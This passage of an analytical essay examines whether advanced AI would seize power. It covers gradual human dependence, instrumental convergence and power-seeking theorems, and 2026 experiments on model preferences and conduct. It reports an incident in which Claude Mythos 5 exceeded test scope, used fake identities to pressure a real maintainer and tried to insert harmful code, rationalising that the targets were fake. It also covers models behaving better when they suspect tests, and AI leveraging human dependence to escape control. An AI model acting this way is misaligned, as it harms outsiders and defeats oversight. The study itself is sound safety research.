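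Events in 2026 seem to have supported Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow economic change more than some of their other reasons. AI can now complete software tasks many times longer than it could in early 2025, yet the world economy is still growing at about its usual pace. This is evidence against the view that more capable AI would transform the economy almost at once. It has little bearing on Yudkowsky's view, since he also expects ordinary growth until a takeover.

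Their doubts about self-improvement look weaker. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, though they admitted that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Within a year, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. In July, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

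Narayanan may be right about jobs, but slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection against an intelligence explosion inside an AI company. The company can use AI to build better AI before hospitals and courts reorganise. He notes that AI research and software engineering are among the first fields under pressure to adapt. Outside limits such as the supply of chips could still slow the process.

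The evidence on human control is mixed. Doctors who rely carelessly on a chatbot still risk being sued for malpractice or breaking professional rules, and in 2024 only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Research inside an AI company has fewer such safeguards. Anthropic already uses AI to estimate how much of its research is led by AI, and Kulveit and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken partly through this kind of dependence.

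### A slow process with an abrupt end

Dependence on AI could grow slowly for decades and still become irreversible at a single point. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that holds under increasing pressure until it shatters.

Suppose a government can survive a mass uprising if at least half of its security forces obey orders. If 60% of its human soldiers would refuse to fire on the crowd and its machines always obey, its survival depends on what share of its forces are machines.

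| Share of forces that are machines | Share that obeys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | The government falls |
| 10% | 46% | The government falls |
| 20% | 52% | The government survives |
| 50% | 70% | The government survives |

The uprising stops working once machines make up about 17% of the forces, long before they do most of the fighting. The government can cross that threshold by buying just a few more drones. The numbers are invented, but they show how a steady change can remove a last resort quite early. At first, human rulers would benefit. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the rulers also came to depend on machines they couldn't overrule.

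A country that relied on AI for essential services and couldn't survive a week without it might still regain control by training people for ten years to take over, then switching the AI off. But this would work only if the AI systems kept running while people prepared to replace them, and if rivals didn't exploit the country's weakness in the meantime. A misaligned AI would have reason to interfere. It might even gain a decisive strategic advantage without any weapons, by threatening to stop working.

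A sudden change could also favour humans. Jedlička thinks events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time until a revolt interrupts them. He warns that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. An uprising that might restore human control in one year might therefore fail if it happened a few years later, and leave humans no further chance.

People may not know whether they have passed the point of no return. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control over military AI could go unnoticed until humans have already given up authority, and it lists the search for such tipping points as a research priority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. But these figures could all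 rise smoothly past the point of no return, as the share of machines does in the table. Running a port without AI for a week would test more directly whether people could still do it, though only for that port.

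## What goals would such a system pursue once nothing could stop it?

If an AI gained control of the world, by conquest or because people had come to depend on it, its next actions would depend on its goals. Nobody can inspect the goals of a system that doesn't exist, so philosophers have tried to work out how much follows from its intelligence alone. The debate centres on two claims that Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. If both are true, a superintelligence might have a final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) that seems absurd to humans, but humans could still predict some of the means it would use.

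Both claims assume that the system has goals at all. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks why a machine that plays chess, manages money and directs air traffic would have to want anything, though he assumes for the sake of argument that it would. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks developers will probably choose to build systems that act on goals, because such systems can replace human workers.

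### Would it discover what is right?

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and he thinks a machine could apply that skill to any goal. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that a machine could combine high intelligence with such goals, and leaves open which combinations are likely.

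The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and follow them. If it is a fact that cruelty is wrong, a superintelligence should be better than people at discovering it. On this view, anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong will also have some motive not to do it, so a machine that started out counting sand would eventually abandon that goal.

Intelligence would make a machine moral only if moral truths exist, high intelligence reveals them, and knowing them changes behaviour. Bostrom doesn't need to deny that they exist. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If so, a machine could know every moral truth and keep pursuing its original goal. Even if he was wrong, a strong enough desire for something else might outweigh the machine's moral beliefs. A machine might also plan superbly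 but lack whatever ability lets people grasp moral truths. Bostrom uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered such preferences irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, and an AI with an equally irrational goal could still be very powerful.

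This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but the minds that companies build may be very unlike a random possible mind. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) in effect gives a modern version of the objection, one that doesn't require moral facts to have a special power to motivate. An AI that learns from a vast amount of human writing also learns about morality. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model even then, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, as Russell had imagined such a system doing. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

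Russell's example does look dated as a story about a machine that misunderstands its instructions. But Bostrom's point was that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, as a con artist understands honesty without being honest. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is mostly evidence of what it understands. Experiments on current models can test more directly how they act.

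### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

In 2008 Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", since people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without feeling an urge to. On his list, an AI would try to preserve itself, keep its final goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology, and acquire more resources. It could seek these things without valuing them for their own sake. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has better algorithms, better computers and more energy.

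Each item has exceptions. For instance, an AI might gain by adopting a sincere commitment to keep its promises if other agents could inspect its goals, because they would then trust it enough to make deals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) goes further and rejects the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent does what a goal requires until it drops the goal, and afterwards no longer has the goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. But the agent chooses to drop the goal while it still has it. If it judges possible futures by how many digits of pi they contain, a future in which it stops caring about pi looks worse.

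A more general criticism is that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it will do. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad says he could use more money too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI would want power enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it, which is more than showing that AI would find power useful.

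### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make the argument exact. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a situation s:

power of s = ((1−γ)/γ) × average over goals of (best achievable total from s − reward for s itself)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient the agent is. The agent can't change its current situation, so the formula leaves out the reward for it. The factor at the front stops the totals from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

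Suppose a machine can either shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to a single end state, while staying on lets it choose one of three others, say remaining in a warehouse, a laboratory or a garden. The machine's goal assigns a value to each of the four end states. If those values are drawn independently from the same distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is best three times in four. If the values range evenly from 0 to 1, shutdown has an average value of 0.5 and the best of the other three averages 0.75, so staying on also gives the machine more power.

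The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. Take any four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the end states, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments like this, avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the possible arrangements. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised that lower bound to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The proportion rises with the number of end states. In the game Pac-Man, dying immediately may be the best policy for only one in a million such goals.

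But the machine in the example loses nothing by staying on. The table shows how often staying on would still be best if the machine did lose something by it, again with values spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| End states available by staying on | No cost | Cost of 0.25 | Cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 27% |
| 9 | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| 99 | 99% | 74% | 49% |

With three end states, the tendency to seek power disappears if doing so carries a penalty equal to a quarter of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes. More options increase the share of goals that favor seeking power, but at that penalty the share can't exceed 75%. So even for goals drawn at random, the theorem gives little guidance about a dangerous attempt to seize power unless we know how large the penalty would be.

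### Do trained systems have random goals?

Turner and colleagues proved their results for perfect planners, averaging over all possible goals. But developers train AI to have particular goals, and Turner later argued that training may not produce a system that tries to maximise its reward.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) responds by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit this training because they earned the same rewards. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

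A trained agent may face a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. The training rewards don't limit how much it values the new end states, so those values can be shuffled as before. If carrying on gives it n different states it can keep returning to, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, that is again three-quarters.

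The result requires that the agent has learned a goal, is patient, and picked up its goal at random from those that fit its training. It also requires that the new situation never lead back to anything the agent saw in training. Real training is unlikely to leave an agent's goals in new situations so unconstrained. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned the wrong goal, but one closely related to the right one rather than a goal of reaching some arbitrary corner of the level.

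Thorstad makes a similar objection with a human example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers describes a possible person who prefers robbery, but Thorstad's upbringing and character make it very unlikely that he would have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more ways to assign the numbers that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He argues that training similarly makes some goals much more probable than others, and that the known cases of AI learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems.

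He also objects to counting options. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the AI counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If AI would behave that way, developers have an easy way to make it safe. If a sensible AI would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

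These objections seem right to me about the theorems, which are poor evidence of what trained systems are likely to want. But they are less reassuring about an AI with unopposed control of the world. No developer can let an AI practise having that control, so the situation would be far outside its training. The AI might have learned decent goals for every situation it has met and still have a strange goal, or no settled goal, for this one.

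The size of the error matters too. Thorstad points out that an AI would technically be misaligned if it valued green tea slightly too much. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that the harm to people hardly mattered to it.

### Is keeping options open the same as seizing power?

Gallow assumes that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has random desires, and asks what she would probably do. For any two actions in a one-off decision, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. But he finds that she is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, if Sia could take a prize today or wait for another day's prize, she would probably wait, because many plans involve waiting and only one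 takes today's prize.

This doesn't imply that Sia will seize power, or even protect herself. In one of Gallow's examples, she can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, because the safe option leaves her no further choices. If the game lasts up to ten rounds, ten of the eleven plans begin that way. The example is unusual, because staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices, but it shows that the result depends on the situation. Having humans around might also increase Sia's choices, because people force decisions on one another. And a bias can be very weak. If someone picks a number between one and a billion, 500,000,000 is more likely than 456,034, but still very unlikely.

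Gallow's method also has a weakness, because it assumes that how much Sia values one possible world is unrelated to how much she values any other. Real goals are rarely like that. An agent that prefers ten paperclips to nine probably prefers eleven to ten, and such an agent has far more use for general resources than one with a separate random preference about every detail of history. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft, Gallow accepts that this is the natural place to object and asks critics which distribution they would use instead, but nobody has a well-supported answer.

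Tarsney's analysis falls between the two sides. He compares options by the range of outcomes each would let an agent bring about, and with what probabilities. If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it expands the range of achievable outcomes in every direction, as extra money or energy might, almost any agent will choose it and take some risk to get it. This gives some support to Bostrom's claims about survival, information and resources.

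But no ranking by power covers every choice. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the agent's chance of a good outcome with each option.

| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Triples one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 100% | 92% |
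| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the worst outcome, while the other wants help reaching the best one. Nobody can say which option gives an agent more power, in a sense that predicts its choice, without knowing something about its goals. Real decisions often involve this kind of trade-off.

The gap matters less when an agent could get close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent with preferences would find that at least as good as its alternatives, and most would find it better. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to have little predictive value in a world of many competing powers, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want. He expects it to have more if an AI has a good chance of near-total control. Such an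 AI might still decline if its prospects were already good, if the attempt meant giving up too much, or if it had an aversion to seeking power. But if we know nothing about its goals, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion.

Power over outcomes doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would happily go along with anyone's suggestion, so each person has complete power over the toppings. They come into conflict only if they want different toppings and won't give way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the related point that countries can seek power without trying to wipe out every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

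*The Veto Variable* (2026), a recent reply to Gallow, does not rely on random goals. It treats the human ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, which gives the AI some incentive to remove that ability. The paper concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, and so gives "an incentive, not a prediction". A weak incentive may be enough for an AI that can remove human control safely and easily, but far too little for one that would have to fight humans to do so.

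### What changes once it has power?

Much of this criticism concerns the drawbacks of seeking power, such as the risk of failure, the harm to others and the lost chance to do other things. For an AI that already controls the world, these drawbacks are in the past or never arose. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to keep acquiring resources even with nobody to compete against. With spacecraft that could copy themselves, expansion would take very few of the AI's resources, since it would only have to build and launch one successfully. How far the AI would expand depends on the kind of goal it has.

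| Kind of goal | Example | Likely expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | As many paperclips as possible | As far as it can reach |
| Satisfiable | Exactly 32 paperclips | Little, if extra effort has any cost |
| Local | Protect the home planet | Possibly large, for defence and computing |
| Impatient | As much as possible, soon | Fast nearby, perhaps none far away |
| Deferential | Do what certain people want | As far as those people want |

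An AI might keep seeking resources even if its goal can be satisfied. Bostrom says that an AI that maximises its chance of success could make 32 paperclips and then keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of error and each check removes nine-tenths of what remains. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points and the fifth by only 0.00009. If its goal includes no penalty for checking, it never has a reason to stop, and more resources always allow more checks. But if each check is penalised as much as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it stops after four. A very slight preference for leaving things alone could therefore be enough to prevent expansion. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* says that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it means to "promote"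 a goal. The paperclip example shows why, since almost no goal is ever finished if any increase in the chance of success counts as promoting it.

An AI that cared only about Earth might still use the rest of the solar system, to build defences or to run computers that work out how best to manage Earth. Bostrom also suggests that a singleton might not develop a technology because it has no use for it, has promised not to, or fears that the technology would threaten its stability. That fear could also keep it from founding distant colonies, which might eventually become rivals.

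Impatience would limit how far an AI expands more than how much it consumes. Bostrom notes that discounting the future at a constant rate doesn't by itself stop expansion, because for a spacecraft launched in a hundred million years, it shrinks the present value of both the resources used and the benefit gained. The delay between using the resources and gaining the benefit is what discourages expansion. If a voyage takes a hundred years and the AI values everything 1% less for each year of delay, the voyage must return about 2.7 times the resources it uses to be worthwhile. At 10% a year it must return about 38,000 times as much, which self-copying machines might manage, and at 50% about 10^30 times. An AI that impatient would probably stay near home but might use up what was there very quickly.

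A deferential AI would pursue the goals of whoever it defers to. It would expand if they wanted more energy or land, and stop if they asked it to. But deference protects people only if it is one of the AI's final goals. Bostrom warns that an AI whose final goal was to calculate digits of pi could serve people faithfully because that was the best way to get more digits, and turn on them as soon as it expected to get more without them.

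A real system would probably have a mixture of goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to care about anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange things. They expect some of these preferences to be open-ended, meaning that no amount would be enough to satisfy them. If each of a hundred preferences had a 5% chance of being open-ended, independently of the rest, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of them was. Even a coalition of AIs that had agreed to share resources would have reason to keep newcomers out.

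However, one open-ended preference doesn't always determine what a system does. The same mixture of preferences might include a dislike of expansion or a wish to leave certain places alone. Thorstad's love of money is fairly open-ended, but his other values keep him from robbing banks. Expansion becomes likely if it conflicts with little else the system cares about. That may be true of expansion into empty space, but it is much less likely to be true of expansion across an inhabited planet.

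### Would a contented system stay contented?

Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a world of easygoing superintelligences would not last. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. In his view, easygoing systems are also worse at hard problems, because training a system to solve harder problems teaches it to notice its errors, look for other routes and keep trying. Developers will therefore keep replacing contented systems with more profitable ones, and if one company stops, its competitors will continue. He compares this to human history, in which many individuals were happy to live in huts but humanity as a whole kept spreading and inventing.

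He adds that a contented AI might itself create an ambitious one. Suppose it wants a 99% chance of making its 32 paperclips and will accept any plan that achieves this. Building a successor that maximises paperclips would meet that target, and might take less effort than any other plan. A weak system's contentment is also poor evidence that a strong one would be content, because the weak system, like a friend who shows no wish to rule the universe, has never had the opportunity.

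The argument about companies applies only while companies can still replace their systems. A contented AI that already controlled the world could forbid new ones. It would have to want to do this and keep watch indefinitely, but that would take far less than a galaxy's resources. The more serious worry is which AI gets control in the first place, since one that wants little has less reason to take it.

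A system can also be persistent without seeking unlimited resources. Yudkowsky's example of persistence, the chess program Stockfish, fights for every pawn but doesn't try to get more computers or arrange more games. He would answer that a general system thinks about the whole world, and that training is more likely to produce a goal covering everything because it is simpler than one with limits on space, time and effort. That may be true, but he gives no measurement. Customers also give developers a reason to build in limits, since they will pay for an AI that works hard on a difficult task but want it to stop when the task is done.

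The AI in the example has no particular reason to choose building an ambitious successor over other acceptable plans, but it may face such choices many times. If there is a 1% chance each year that it builds one, the chance that it will have done so is 63% after a century and 95% after three centuries. The change is also hard to reverse, because the successor would resist.

Whether the yearly risk could be close to zero depends on whether the AI values its limits or merely lacks ambition. If its goal is "at least 32 paperclips", it has no reason to object to a successor that makes trillions. If its goal is "32 paperclips, and no further effort by me or anything I build", that successor would be a failure, and the AI's reasons for preserving its goals would also help preserve its limits. Both AIs would behave the same way until they had the chance to build a successor.

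## What does the behaviour of today's AI systems show?

If an AI that values its limits and one that merely lacks ambition behave alike until they have a chance to take control, people may not be able to tell which one they have by watching it beforehand. Researchers can't test this by giving a current model control of the world, but they can ask models what they prefer, put them in charge of simulated communities, and see what they do when breaking the rules would help them finish a task.

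### Do models have stable preferences?

Predictions about what an AI would do with absolute power usually assume that it wants some outcomes more than others, and keeps wanting them. Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models do have such preferences, and that these become more coherent as models become more capable. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking. The method gives each outcome a value μ and a noise level σ, which allows for some inconsistency:

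chance of choosing A over B = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If both noise levels are 1, a model picks A 76% of the time when A's value is one point higher, and 92% of the time when it is two points higher. Researchers can also use the values to calculate exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life. An AI that controlled the world's medicine could act on such a rate.

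The models' stated preferences do seem to be consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for checking, and 88.9% in the worst case. But the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a model can consistently rank an outcome first in a questionnaire without doing anything extra to bring it about.

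*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It had models choose between actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than the preferences the models stated. A model's preferences may also depend on its role. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the countries a model favours change with the context it is used in, and questions whether a model has a single set of values. No model has been in charge of a planet, so if values do vary with context, preferences measured in a chat window are weak evidence of what an AI would do in that role.

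### What do models do with power in experiments?

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested when AI models will help people seek power. The researchers sent 576 requests to 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from someone else. Refusal rates rose in this order for all 24 models. When the user would take power from someone else, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% if the loser was an individual to 41.3% if it was a whole society.

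Models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. But the requests didn't specify a method, and some ways of taking power are legitimate, such as winning a promotion that displaces one's boss. The models also answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results reflect something like a first reaction.

When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request, but rose by only 43% for comparison requests that shifted no power. This is mildly reassuring about whether AIs would help each other take over, though a single message from a stranger is very different from a plan among copies of the same model.

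*PowerBench* is about power for the user, but a model that won't help with a coup might still accept authority for itself. Offering it authority in a conversation would be a weak test, because the model loses nothing by declining and has probably learned in training that declining is the expected answer. Simulations are somewhat better tests, because their agents have to use the authority they get.

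In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of AI agents govern a shared, exhaustible resource by proposing laws and voting on them. Across two baseline games and eight underlying models, they passed 36% of the proposed limits on how much each member could take. They passed only four of the 248 proposed laws (1.6%) whose ballots named members to expel.

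The agents may have shown restraint, or they may have been protecting themselves, since any agent that voted for an expulsion could be expelled next. They also needed each other's votes, unlike an absolute ruler.

The design of *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) could help to separate the effects of a model's character from those of its circumstances. AI agents play institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament, under three systems of government that differ in oversight and executive power. Nothing in the simulation steers them towards corruption. If the same model abused its position only where oversight was weak, its good conduct elsewhere would be poor evidence of how it would behave with no oversight. However, another language model scores the abuses and may miss some, and no real person loses anything, as in the resource game.

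### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an AI model targeted some real people during a test of its hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

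In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute could not tell at first "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise.

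*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that belief mattered by replaying the run in a simulation. The researchers edited the summary that the model relied on to remember its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with its task, it went ahead in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still went ahead in three of 25 runs.

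Information about who would get hurt made almost no difference, while a direct prohibition stopped the model in 22 of 25 cases. This is worrying because an AI that nobody could overrule would have to set its own prohibitions.

Järviniemi and colleagues call part of the problem "motivated reasoning". They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took signs that the project used an AI coding assistant as evidence that its maintainer was an AI. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than any other model compared, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think the model was probably biased towards finishing its task, though they say this is hard to establish.

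This is much closer to an employee who will cheat an outsider to meet a deadline than to an AI that wants to rule. But the trait would be dangerous in a very powerful system, since almost any large task affects outsiders.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models got into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test was set up incorrectly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the faulty set-up rather than misaligned goals, a position it later walked back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both security failures and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do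 harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Do newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios with the same temptation and tested eight models on them. They recorded how often each model attempted the final harmful step against an outsider. When a model did not attempt that step, they looked in its written reasoning for the main reason.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for stopping short |
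|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5. OpenAI's got worse, with the rate rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater ability may partly explain such increases, because more capable models run into fewer obstacles.

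The two models that scored 0%, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, stopped for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the step to be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the step to be too difficult. Judged by their scores alone, they would seem equally safe. But an AI with control of the Earth would face hardly any practical obstacles, so it would be held back only if it judged a step to be wrong or outside its task.

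But all these numbers are harder to interpret because models' beliefs about their situation may have raised or lowered them. A model that thinks its targets are fake may do things it wouldn't do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than it would be if the model believed the targets were real. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than better detection of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point.

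Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attempts the final step when it suspects a test, and otherwise attempts it 60% of the time, as Mythos 5 did. For suspicion alone to explain the drop to 0.3% overall, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. That could be true, since a model may not write down every suspicion, but it is a very high rate. Better training probably explains some of the improvement.

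### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claimed, among other things, that they were unlikely to have strong abilities they could conceal, and that severe hidden misalignment across all situations was very unlikely. It also said it might be wrong if models recognised tests more often than Anthropic believed, or if their abilities and tendencies changed suddenly with scale.

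In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

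If today's models are safe because of their character, a more capable model with the same character should be safe too, but if they are safe because they couldn't carry out a catastrophe, that reason gets weaker with every generation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) had also cited the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 in agreeing that the risk was low. METR's time horizons now grow roughly tenfold a year, so a judgement based on limited capability needs to be revisited often.

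### What can good behaviour without power reveal?

Yudkowsky's point about contented weak systems applies to every current model. None could take over the world, so the fact that none has tried is almost worthless as evidence about whether one would if it could. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes testing what a model can do from testing whether it will misbehave. A model has to succeed at a task to show that it can do it, but it can pass a test of conduct for several reasons.

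Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI would seize control if it safely could, and then sees it behave well in some situation. How much that should lower their estimate depends on how likely a power-seeking AI would be to behave well in the same situation. The figures below are invented and assume that a harmless AI would always behave well.

| Situation | Chance that a power-seeking AI behaves well | Suspicion afterwards |
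|---|---|---|
| It has no chance of success | 99% | 19.8% |
| It could succeed, but suspects a test | 90% | 18.4% |
| It could succeed, and thinks the chance is real | 10% | 2.4% |

An observer can learn much only from the last situation, and nobody can safely arrange it when the prize is control of the world. Testers can offer an AI a smaller prize that it believes is real, but then they have to assume that an AI that passes up a small prize would also pass up an enormous one. That assumption could be wrong, because an AI waiting for a better opportunity would pass up the small prize too.

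Repeating the test doesn't solve this. A thousand good results provide little more evidence than one if the AI suspected a test each time, because the same cause probably produced them all.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. An AI hiding its aims would have little reason to target a stranger's software project during a government test, where people were likely to notice. Mythos 5's conduct is therefore fairly good evidence that it wasn't following a patient plan to hide its aims, at least in those runs. It is also good evidence that its training had failed to make it reliably considerate of third parties.

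### The case for trusting trained dispositions

It may be too suspicious to treat the AI as a stranger with hidden aims, as the table above does. Developers train models on a huge variety of situations, and the network that learns to respect limits in those situations is the same one that would choose whether to respect them once it was powerful. A model that behaved well only while it was weak would need a goal that favours waiting, an ability to tell when its situation had changed, and a tendency to act differently once it had. Training could produce each of these, but a general habit of respecting limits seems simpler to learn.

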